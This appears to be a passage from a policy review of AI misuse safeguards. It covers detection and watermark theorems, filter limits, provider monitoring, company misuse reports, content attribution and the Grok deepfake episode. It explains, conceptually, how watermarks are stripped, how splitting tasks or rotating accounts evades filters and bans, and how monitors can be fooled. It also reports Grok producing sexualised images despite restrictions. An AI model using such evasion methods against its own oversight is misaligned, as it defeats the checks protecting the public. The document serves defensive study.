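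The bound holds for any two sources, including cameras and image generators. The prediction that detection will keep getting harder also assumes that better models have a lower TV. Sadasivan and colleagues supported this assumption with experiments on small models trained on artificial three-token sequences, and on four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. To make the GPT-2 estimate feasible, they sorted all tokens into five groups. TV fell as the models grew in both experiments, but this is weak evidence about current chatbots. Training on human feedback rewards answers that people like, which need not resemble what people write, so a more capable system's output could remain easy to distinguish from human writing.

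We can use measured accuracy to check how much the bound matters today. If the best commercial image detector's AUROC of 0.98 held for pictures in general, the TV between real and generated pictures would have to be at least 0.8. The low scores of open image detectors would then be due more to their training and design than to any mathematical limit.

### Why more text helps, and when it stops helping

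An investigator often has more than one message to work with, such as hundreds of posts from a suspicious social media account. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) showed that if all the samples are independent and come from the same source, TV for the whole collection approaches 1 exponentially as the collection grows. The number of samples needed for a given AUROC grows with 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single sample, so halving that distance quadruples the number needed.

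Suppose a certain turn of phrase appears in 55% of AI-written posts and 45% of human posts, and the posts differ in no other way. The total variation distance (TV) is 0.1 for one post, which makes detection nearly hopeless. It rises to about 0.68 for 100 independent posts and about 0.96 for 400.

In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two. If the classifier's scores followed a normal distribution, a second passage alone would raise the AUROC only to about 0.81. The researchers also rebuilt the training set from pairs of passages, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of extra evidence.

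Detection needs more samples when the samples depend on one another, as sentences on the same topic do, and when AI text contains human-like parts. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) gives a lower bound on total variation for long texts, and the distance used in that bound shrinks in proportion to the human-like share. If that share is half, the same guarantee requires four times as much text.

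An adversary can undermine the argument more thoroughly by changing how the AI text reads. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (Ponde, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves that an adversary with enough examples of human writing can bring TV as close to zero as he likes. The proof requires strong assumptions, including that a single parameter describes how people choose their wording on every subject. If an adversary could do this in practice, collecting more messages would help detection little, because TV for n independent messages is at most n times TV for one. If TV were 0.001 per message, it would be at most 0.1 for 100 messages.

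### One detector for many writers

These results treat human writing as a single source, although people write very differently. In *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, Garland (2026) considers a university that receives one essay and does not know how its author usually writes. If the university wants to protect every student from a false positive rate above some limit, it must set the threshold for the student whose writing is closest to the AI system's:

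true positive rate ≤ allowed false positive rate + TV to the nearest human writer

If a detector may wrongly flag at most 1% of a student's honest essays, and the distance between that student's writing and the AI system's is 0.05, it can catch at most 6% of AI-written essays. A university might instead accept a higher rate for some students and limit only the average. If 10% of students write within 0.05 of the AI system, a detector that catches 80% of AI essays must wrongly flag at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05), or 7.5%, of all honest essays.

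Garland chose these numbers as illustrations, and nobody has measured the true distances. But the limit comes from differences among people, so it would remain even if AI systems stopped improving. It applies only to a detector that sees a single text and nothing else.

Schnell points out that an investigator can change the evidence. A watermark makes AI text differ more from human text, and can bring TV close to 1 in a long passage. A signed origin record adds information that the words do not contain. An instructor can also ask the student questions about the essay that someone who had not written it would struggle to answer. The bound still applies in each case, but the new evidence better distinguishes AI writing from human writing.

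### Whether a watermark can survive a determined adversary

A strong watermark, as Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) define it in *Watermarks in the Sand*, is one that an adversary with limited computing power cannot remove without clearly lowering the output's quality. They proved that no such watermark can exist if the adversary has two abilities:

- He can judge whether a changed output is still as good a response to the original prompt.
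- He can make small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often and that, over many steps, can lead to almost any other good response.

The attacker does not need the secret key, the unmarked model or another model of equal ability. The proof relies on the requirement for few false positives. To avoid flagging unmarked text, a watermark can cover only a small share of the good responses to a prompt, so someone who moves far enough among those responses will almost certainly reach one without the mark. The new response can differ in meaning from the original. A cheating student, for example, can use any essay that would earn the same grade.

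Both assumptions are plausible for ordinary prose. Judging a text is usually no harder than writing it, and Zhang and colleagues expect judging to become easier as models improve. When a prompt has only one good answer, even small changes would make that answer worse, but a watermark can't be added in that case either.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea on three text watermarks from 2023, using a small open model. The average detection scores fell from between 3.5 and 8.2 standard deviations above normal to between 0.7 and 1.6, too low to flag even at a 5% false positive rate. When GPT-4 compared the texts that had lost the mark with their originals, it preferred the originals only slightly, by an average of 0.07 to 0.09 on a scale from −1 to +1. The test did not include SynthID-Text, but the theorem applies to every watermark if the theorem's assumptions hold.

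The proof guarantees success only after enough changes, and the adversary has to check the quality while making them. A watermark that survives ordinary edits can therefore still add work for the adversary, and it catches anyone who copies an answer unchanged.

Forgery is a separate problem. Sadasivan and colleagues found a way to make human-written text pass as the output of a model with an early watermark, without the key. A provider's calculated false positive rates therefore hold only for people who are not trying to imitate the watermark.

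### What a filter cannot recognise

A passive detector can fail when a text contains no evidence of who wrote it. A filter that checks for harm has an advantage, because a harmful answer is useful only if the user can extract the harmful content from it. The theorems about prevention therefore concern filters that cannot extract that content themselves or that have access to too little of the user's activity.

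In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) first apply Rice's theorem to the programs that language models write. The theorem implies that no algorithm, and so no filter, can correctly decide for every program whether it will behave in some forbidden way. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is finite, but malware detection shows that the problem is hard in practice too.

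They also proved a limit on filters that read only the output, for outputs of limited length. If a model can encode its answer in any way the user requests, such a filter cannot distinguish harmless text from harmful text in a code it does not know, so it would have to block everything to be certain of blocking all harmful answers. This result does not cover a filter that also reads the request, such as Anthropic's exchange classifier.

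Even a filter that judges every exchange correctly can fail to prevent harm, because a user can divide a forbidden task into harmless parts, ask for each part in a separate conversation and combine the answers. In the worst case, this method defeats any output filter that allows at least two different outputs.

The user must already know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. An expert might, but a novice who wants a weapon probably would not, so the argument is weaker for weapons, where developers have put most of their effort. Assembling a scam takes far less specialist knowledge. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a security problem, by controlling who has access and monitoring what each user does. A provider can compare a user's conversations even if its filter checks them one at a time.

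*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives a more general result. If a model can produce every finite text, a perfect filter exists if and only if an algorithm can decide, for every text, whether the rules forbid it. A ban on a list of phrases meets this condition, but a ban on programs that would take a harmful action does not. For a rule that fails the condition, any filter that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

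Every deployed model has a limit on the length of its answers, so the number of possible outputs is finite. A perfect filter therefore exists in principle, as a list of every forbidden text. But that does not help a developer who has no practical way to write the list.

The same work shows that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions if it sees every action and can block any of them, even though no filter can always predict from a program's code whether the program will take a forbidden action. Such a monitor could prevent an AI agent from ever making a bank transfer, but it could not reliably stop the agent from sending scam messages, because only their content makes them harmful.

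### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Developers want filters that use much less computation than the model. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful requests from innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic messages that nobody can read without doing a set amount of computation, which can be within reach of a large model but too much for a fast filter.

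Ball and colleagues also showed that there can be a model and a definition of harm for which no efficient filter can tell harmful outputs from safe ones, even if the filter uses more computing time than the model.

Neither theorem shows that any model now in use has this weakness. Ball and colleagues describe their model's behaviour as contrived, because it looks for hidden instructions and follows them. They argue that artificial-looking weaknesses in cryptography have later led to real attacks, and cite the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. This precedent is a reason for caution, but not evidence about how ordinary models handle harmful requests.

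The theorems also do not cover filters with access to the model's internal workings, so they do not apply to linear probes or refusals. This gives developers another reason, besides saving compute, to use probes and refusals alongside separate classifiers, though it does not prove that either works.

### What remains possible

The theorems rule out perfect protection but give little indication of how often a real defence will fail. Amer and colleagues show that even when no filter can enforce a rule perfectly, for any fixed pattern of use there is a filter that blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones as rarely as desired, though there is no general method for building it.

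A low average error can still leave a large risk from adversaries, because they do not behave like average users. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected loss per use:

expected loss ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the share of uses that come from an adversary, σ is the adversary's chance of success, and λ is the minimum loss from a success. Suppose one use in a million comes from someone seeking a weapon, 5% of these attempts succeed, and each success causes at least $1 billion of damage. The expected loss is then at least $50 per use, however rarely the filter makes mistakes on ordinary traffic.

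Defenders can reduce σ, and they can reduce α by making attempts too expensive for some people. None of these theorems sets a minimum for either. The two models that the UK AI Security Institute compared were subject to the same mathematical limits, yet the second took an expert about 40 times as long to jailbreak.

The theorems about removing watermarks and evading filters assume someone who knows about the defence and works to defeat it. Many misusers may never make that effort. If 80% of misusers took no precautions, a defence that caught 90% of them and only 5% of the others would still catch 73% overall. That would spare many fraud victims, but it would be less useful against weapons, because the people it missed would mostly be the careful ones, who are probably also more capable of carrying out an attack.

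Amer and colleagues conclude that a rule about the meaning or effect of outputs should specify a tolerated error rate, the expected use and the kind of adversary it should withstand. A regulator could then test whether a provider meets the rule, whereas testing could not show that a system will never produce a harmful answer.

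## Can a provider catch misuse in its own usage records?

Usage monitoring can reveal a forbidden task even when a user has split it into harmless requests, because the provider stores the exchanges and can compare them later.

### From stored records to a ban

Anthropic stores prompts and answers from its most capable models and uses software to search them for signs of misuse. It deletes them after 30 days unless the software has flagged them or the law requires it to keep them, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The software can work more slowly than a classifier that blocks in real time, because no user is waiting, and it can look for patterns that no single request contains. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends slightly different wordings of the same request, hundreds if necessary, until one gets through.

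When something looks suspicious, investigators search for other sessions and accounts run by the same people, such as accounts that connect through the same proxy. Then a person reads the flagged material. At Anthropic, only a small group of approved reviewers can open business customers' retained conversations, and each access goes into a log they cannot alter.

If the reviewers confirm misuse, the company bans the accounts and tries to identify who was behind them. It may also share its findings with governments and other companies, as Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains. Finally, it uses the case to improve its filters, which can prevent similar misuse by others. When Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it planned to generate synthetic jailbreaks resembling any it discovered and train a new classifier on them.

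A filter can also lead a provider to investigate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which the company's biology classifier blocked every exchange about a grant application to find and engineer mutations that enhance chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Reviewers noticed that the work was to take place at a military research institute and looked further. They found a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

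### What single requests hide

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters of a pattern across conversations. A user asks in one conversation about weaknesses in a company's software, and in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question could come from a security engineer, but together they may point to an attack.

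Some frauds can't be detected from a single conversation, even a complete one. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on over 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, the personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 users. The instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and nothing in a single exchange showed that the user was paying to talk to what he thought was a woman. The fraud is much easier to recognise from records that show one operator running thousands of personas.

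Anthropic also describes an Iranian who was building phishing pages and spyware. Claude refused nine out of ten of his openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently once he split the work into small web-development tasks across several sessions. Engineers in northern Yemen used the same method to develop rocket guidance software.

A provider can store every request and still miss misuse. A Russian buyer used Claude to obtain European goods for military customers, and his requests consisted of price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches. Anthropic calls such activity particularly hard to identify because each request looks mundane. But this buyer also used Claude to write briefings for his director that openly described evading European trade controls, which a more careful buyer would have written himself.

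### Redwood Research's case for tolerating jailbreaks

If monitoring works well enough, a provider might not need a model that resists every jailbreak. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes this argument in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*. Redwood wrote it when Claude 2 and GPT-4 were the leading models, and it assumes safeguards no stronger than theirs.

Its main example is bioterrorism. The provider would remove specialised biology from its general model and offer it only through a separate service, at perhaps five times the price. Its users would have to prove their identity, for instance with a passport. Several different automated monitors would check the requests and answers, and experts would read the most suspicious ones. The provider would permanently ban anyone caught seeking help with a weapon and report them to the FBI. It would also permanently ban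 anyone who attempted a jailbreak.

The argument depends on an asymmetry. Someone building a weapon needs many useful answers, while the provider has to catch only one of the requests. If the monitors catch each harmful request with probability c, independently of the others, the chance of catching the user within n requests is

P(caught) = 1 − (1 − c)^n

Redwood supposes that experts can read only one in a thousand innocent requests, and that monitors set to flag that few catch 5% of a competent attacker's requests. If the attacker's project needs 100 requests, the provider has a 99.4% chance of catching the attacker before the project is finished. The table gives the chance for other values.

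| Harmful requests needed | c = 1% | c = 5% | c = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 30 | 26% | 79% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% | almost 100% |

Monitoring also makes it harder to find a jailbreak. Paid testers, working with permission, sent almost 200,000 queries to find one serious flaw in Anthropic's newest classifiers. An attacker who tried this on a monitored service would risk a ban with each failed attempt. But the attacker could practise on an open-weight model or another company's service and hope that the jailbreak also works on the monitored one. Redwood would let its own red team practise this way too.

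Redwood accepts weaker monitoring for cybercrime. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so Redwood expects AI to do harm mainly by making their work cheaper. Stopping users from making more than 100,000 criminal requests might be enough to keep the damage below $100 million. A few hundred missed requests would matter little, though they could be disastrous in biology.

### When one success is enough

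The 99.4% figure applies to one attacker. If 200 people tried independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 70%. Redwood proposes closing the service or restricting it substantially once more than three FBI investigations are open. If attackers came one after another and the provider caught each one immediately, the chance of a success before the fourth case that warranted an arrest would be only about 2.3%. If they all came in the same week, the rule would help much less.

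The number of requests an attacker needs matters even more. If a single good answer gave him what he lacked, the provider would have a 5% chance of noticing, and he would already have read the answer. Redwood acknowledges that up to 30 requests might be enough if a model supplied excellent high-level ideas. It doubts that such ideas would help much with bioterrorism, but says its argument may depend on this. For any harm that a few good answers could enable, only a safeguard that acts before the answers are delivered can help.

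Another weak point is the assumption that each request gives the provider an independent chance to catch the attacker. An attacker who finds a disguise that none of the monitors recognises can use it for all 100 requests. If one attacker in ten has such a disguise, the provider can catch at most 90% of attackers, however many requests they make. Redwood wants to reduce this risk by using monitors built on different models and hiding random parts of the text from some of them, so that no single disguise works on all of them.

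The reviewers must also be quick. In one 2026 case, criminals using Claude went from a stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Redwood suggests suspending users who have many requests waiting for review, which would stop some such attacks but also interrupt innocent customers.

Reviewers then have to recognise misuse when they read it. Anthropic found researchers redesigning toxins for projects that might produce either medicines or weapons, and it does not claim that they intended harm. Even an expert who reads an entire conversation of this kind may be unable to tell whether it is misuse.

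### Whether a ban costs anything

A ban deters people only if they cannot easily replace the account. If monitors catch 5% of harmful requests, someone who makes 100 can expect to be caught five times. If each catch costs him a $10 account, he loses $50 but keeps every answer he has already read. But if each account requires a real passport, he needs about six identities, and the police may be able to find him after the first catch.

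The companies' own cases show how easily users can replace banned accounts. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. Anthropic banned the operators of the covert biology platform in May 2026, and they regained access within days. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes automated systems that register new accounts and switch between them.

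Other misusers have no account of their own to lose. A French-speaking activist attacked European political parties for a month using API keys (the codes that give software access to a model) stolen from Anthropic's customers. His requests were mixed with those of the keys' owners. Banning the account in such a case also cuts off the customer whose key was stolen.

These cases count against relying on bans for ordinary accounts, but they do not refute Redwood's proposal for biology, because none of these people had to show a passport to a service with a small, vetted group of users. Anthropic has since reached a similar position, that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities. It can also require suspicious users of its ordinary services to verify their identity. But verification can fail too. One criminal group sent people to fake verification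 pages, let them complete a genuine identity check for another service, and took over the verified session.

### What the companies have found

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google regularly publish accounts of the misuse they have stopped. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found most of them through its own detection systems or investigations.

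| Operation | What led Anthropic to it | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | A tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner | A radio station was broadcasting the content daily |
| Political posts in Kenya | A tip from OpenAI, which had seen banned users return | The user had produced posts in batches of 50 |
| Election manipulation in Malaysia | Internal detection | The platform was running about 1,000 fake accounts |
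| Guided rockets in Yemen | Internal investigation | The group had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success |

The first two operations show that outsiders sometimes notice what a provider's own monitoring has missed.

Anthropic seldom states how long an operation had run before the company acted, but some cases allow a rough estimate. Suspected members of the criminal group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks. A network of around 70 fake news sites was publishing coordinated articles by 11 September 2025, at least eleven weeks before the earliest ban the report could include. Anthropic still counts this as early because the sites had attracted few real readers. By that standard, a provider can act slowly and still prevent most of the harm from propaganda, but the same delay would allow far more harm in a network intrusion.

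A ban also does not undo work the user has already finished. A consultant used Claude to design a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's intelligence service. The system runs on the service's own computers with a local model, so closing his account ended the design work but did not affect the system.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements, translate messages and produce daily reports that estimated how much more each victim could pay. A few users gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice. OpenAI believes the group was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but its evidence comes mainly from what the scammers typed, and it could not verify their figures.

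The same report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. OpenAI learned of this only because the user came back and the company was reviewing the account.

Misusers often spread their work over several companies' models, so each company sees only part of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a Russian influence operation had returned after an earlier ban and was using ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video generators. In 2026 Google found an unknown software flaw that criminals planned to exploit on a large scale. The style of the criminals' code, including an invented severity score, convinced Google that an AI model had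 helped write it. The model was probably not Gemini, so Google's own usage records would probably have shown no sign of the misuse.

### What the reports cannot show

A provider can count the accounts it bans but not the misusers it never notices, so published cases don't show its detection rate. They also probably over-represent careless misusers. Anthropic says its cases are notable and novel rather than typical.

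Trends in these figures are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, as Anthropic concludes. But the study included only bans with enough detail for a full assessment, and a change in what investigators looked for or recorded could also have raised the share.

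A deliberate search gives some idea of what routine monitoring leaves unexamined. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential.

Redwood proposes measuring detection directly by having red teams who know the general design of the monitoring try to make about 50 varied bioterrorism requests without getting caught. If the monitoring catches 5% of requests, the provider should catch at least one request in about 92% of such attempts. Outsiders would learn more about a provider's monitoring from the published results of this kind of test than from a longer list of bans.

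### The dispute over storing customers' data

Many businesses had zero-data-retention contracts, under which the provider's software checks each exchange and the provider then discards it, so the provider can't compare requests over time. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required exchanges with Fable 5, Mythos 5 and future models of similar ability to be stored for 30 days on every platform that offered them. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

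Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not follow. But in a risk report quoted by Axios, it called storage "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Its own cases offer some support for this claim. The covert biology platform had used a zero-retention service to hide its content, and its users kept reaching Claude through such services after the ban.

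Banks, hospitals and law firms objected that they could not hand over the data. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* cites conflicts with privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, firms would also have had to notify their customers and rewrite contracts. Many accepted that someone should review suspicious activity, but wanted their own staff to do it, because the law restricts who may see legal advice or reports on drug safety.

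On 19 August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*. The customer keeps the content on its own systems, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated software looks for patterns across related exchanges. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity, which they can use to decide whether to act against the account. Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception, because US law requires OpenAI to report them. The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* that outsiders could not check the central privacy claim until OpenAI published the technical details, which it had promised for September.

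In September Anthropic announced a similar system, developed with more than 100 customers. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts under their own keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and sends any flags to the customer.

| Arrangement | Who holds the content | What the provider's staff can see | Who reviews a flag |
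|---|---|---|---|
| Zero retention | Nobody at the provider, once the software has checked it | Signals about single exchanges | Nobody at the provider can review the content |
| 30-day rule | Anthropic or its cloud partner | Flagged conversations, with every access logged | Anthropic's approved reviewers |
| Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI without the keys | Category and severity of the alert | The customer, while OpenAI decides on enforcement |
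| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on | The customer | No content | The customer's staff |

Both new systems suit a bank whose access key has been stolen, because the bank wants to find the thief and its staff know what normal use looks like. The systems are less suited to cases where the customer is itself misusing the model or reselling access to someone who is. Under Anthropic's design, the flag would go to the organisation under suspicion. OpenAI would at least learn that something serious had happened, but it would have to decide whether to ban the customer without reading the evidence. Both companies therefore depend more on checking customers before they grant these terms.

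The new systems may also be worse at linking one attacker's activity across several customers, since each customer holds its own records. Neither company explained in its announcement how its software would make that link. Anthropic also has not disclosed the length of its rolling window, which Help Net Security notes is important for judging what an attacker could hide by spacing out requests.

Anthropic planned to phase in its system during the autumn. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention, so for those customers Anthropic gave up the comparison across requests that it had called essential a month earlier.

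## Once harmful content is circulating, what can be traced, removed or punished?

A provider's records can identify a misuser only if someone knows which provider to ask. A victim or police officer who finds a sexual deepfake on a forum usually has only the file. To trace it, they must work out which model made it, which account requested it and which person used the account.

| Question | Evidence that can answer it | What can defeat it |
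|---|---|---|
| Which model? | A watermark, a signed origin record, or traces typical of one generator | Editing, rewriting, or a generator that investigators have never sampled |
| Which account? | The provider's stored requests, or a request made in public | Deleted records, or a stolen access key |
| Which person? | Payment details, identity checks, network addresses, seized devices | False details, or a provider beyond the reach of the courts |

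### Naming the model

If a picture carries no mark, software can compare its accidental traces with those of known generators. *Proto-LeakNet* (2025) distinguishes two versions of this task. In closed-set attribution, the software must assign every picture to a generator in its training data, so it will be wrong whenever the real source is not in that data. In open-set attribution, it can also label a picture "unknown".

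Attributing AI-generated images to known generators is close to solved on benchmarks. The method in *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection and Attribution* (2025) was nearly 100% accurate on most groups of known generators and about 90% on the hardest. New generators are the main difficulty because, according to *Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution* (2025), most attribution software needs retraining for each one. Much of the earlier research on unknown generators also used GANs, which *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026) describes as generally easier to tell apart than diffusion models or commercial systems.

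When *Face-trace* (2026) cannot match pictures of faces to a known generator, it groups them by similarity, so that each group may correspond to one unknown generator. Investigators could use these groups to connect pictures from several forums to a single tool before they identify it.

Rewriting text removes much of the evidence of which model wrote it. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, trained a classifier to recognise which of seven language models had written a passage about financial risk. He then had other models rewrite the passages and tested the classifier again.

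| Version of the passage | Correct model named |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% |
| Translated and translated back | 96.7% |
| Paraphrased | 53.1% |
| Rewritten to hide its source | 46.9% |
| Rewritten in the style of company filings | 29.0% |

A classifier trained on examples of the same kinds of rewriting recovered to over 99% accuracy. When its training left out changes of style, it was only 83.4% accurate on them. Random guessing would score about 14%.

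Armstrong also allowed the software to give no answer when several sources seemed plausible. This worked for paraphrases, where it confidently named the wrong model in only about 0.3% of cases. After the change of style, it did so in 41% of cases on average, and in 86% for the worst-affected model. An investigator therefore cannot rely on the software's confidence to avoid accusing the wrong company, especially since a real case would involve more than seven candidates.

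### From the model to a person

Correctly identifying the model that produced a file still leaves every user of that model as a suspect. The provider can narrow this down by searching any requests it has kept for one that produced the file. The search is unnecessary when the request was public. For example, xAI's chatbot Grok replies to users who mention it on the social network X, so anyone can see which account asked for a picture.

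An account name alone may not identify the person using it. Providers may hold payment details and network addresses, but police generally need a legal order to get them. Child sexual abuse material is an exception in the United States, where online services must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearinghouse that passes reports to the police. Police have arrested several people for making such material with Grok, in some cases because X had reported them to NCMEC, according to the technology blog Techdirt. Services have no equivalent duty to report pictures of adults, so an adult victim usually has to persuade the police or a court to demand the records.

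### How platforms find what to remove

A picture can be removed without knowing who made it. The victim usually has to find and report it first, and the platform may then fail to act. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes a 2024 audit of X in which the platform promptly removed images that the auditors reported for copyright infringement, but within three weeks had removed none of those they reported as non-consensual nudity. A likely reason for the difference is that US copyright law exposes a platform to liability if it ignores a valid notice, while no federal law then did the same for intimate images.

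Once a platform has identified an abusive picture, it can search for copies by comparing fingerprints, which are short codes that software computes from pictures. One simple method shrinks the picture to a grey grid nine cells wide and eight high, then records whether the left cell is brighter in each pair of horizontal neighbours, giving 64 yes-or-no values. Compression and resizing change few of these values, so the platform can treat two pictures as the same if their fingerprints differ in, say, five places or fewer. Cropping or mirroring changes many more, so the platform can miss these copies.

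Platforms can share fingerprints of pictures without sharing the pictures themselves. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Was your intimate image shared online without your consent?* (2026) refers victims to StopNCII, a service that computes the fingerprint on the victim's own device and sends only the fingerprint to participating companies.

Fingerprint matching works against reposts of a known picture, but a newly generated picture has a new fingerprint, even if it shows the same woman and comes from the same original photograph. As generation becomes cheaper, people can more easily replace a blocked picture instead of disguising it.

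### The 48-hour duty

The Take It Down Act, which became US law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made ones. It also gave platforms a year to set up a removal process. According to the National Law Review, a valid request must identify the image, state a good-faith belief that it is non-consensual and give contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find known copies. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the civil penalty for platforms at $53,088 per violation.

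Enforcement began on 19 May 2026, when the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests or offer no way to make them. Within days it had sent warning letters to twelve "nudify" sites, which use AI to undress people in photographs. The Southern Maryland Chronicle (2026) reported that the sites had apparently violated the law by failing to give victims a clear removal process. The FTC was using a removal requirement against businesses that do most of their harm by generating images. In principle, such a site could comply by adding a request form and still make the pictures.

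In September, the FTC was still inviting complaints in its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). By early December, it had apparently not taken any platform to court under the Act. Six months of warnings are not enough to show whether platforms now meet the deadline.

The law's wording limits it in two ways. The FTC warning letter describes the duty as covering "known identical copies", which may leave out altered versions. The Act also covers only nudity and sexually explicit conduct, so a fake picture of a woman in a bikini probably falls outside it, even if she finds it humiliating. Many of the pictures in the largest case so far were of that kind.

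### The Grok images of January 2026

On 29 December 2025, xAI enabled Grok's account on X to edit pictures. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images from Grok in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many. Users asked Grok to undress women and children in real photographs or put them in sexual poses.

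The reporters ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days and classified 12,995 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That rate implies about 3 million sexualised images in total.

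The two figures differ partly because CCDH also counted men and children. It also counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear. Neither method could establish whether the person shown had consented. CCDH's estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children rests on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age would widen it.

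Grok posted each of these images publicly as its reply, so they were public as soon as they were made. Fontana and colleagues point out that making a sexual deepfake used to involve finding a tool, obtaining a photograph, generating the picture in private and then posting it somewhere else. X combined these steps into one, which removed the interval in which a platform might have checked the picture before anyone saw it. If Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, it made about 546,000 on average every 48 hours, the time that the Take It Down Act now allows for removing one.

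Around 8 January, X limited image creation to paying users, which Conger and colleagues say significantly reduced the number of images. On 14 January it added technical restrictions and said it would no longer let anyone prompt Grok's X account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions did not extend to Grok's separate app and website.

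Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test in which nine reporters gave Grok prompts after the new limits took effect. The security company Malwarebytes reports that Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts and, five days later, for 29 of 43. In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that the subject was vulnerable or would be humiliated. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical prompts, so Grok's failures reflect how xAI had built and guarded it more than the limits of current safeguards.

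Fontana and colleagues measured how many sexualised pictures of real people remained on X between 19 February and 27 March. They sampled 2 million public conversations with Grok and used an AI model to screen the 50,041 in which Grok had made an image they could still retrieve. One of the researchers reviewed the 2,643 conversations the model flagged and confirmed that in 1,526 a user had asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and received it. That is 3.05% of the conversations screened, or 2.94% without the 57 in which users said the picture was of themselves.

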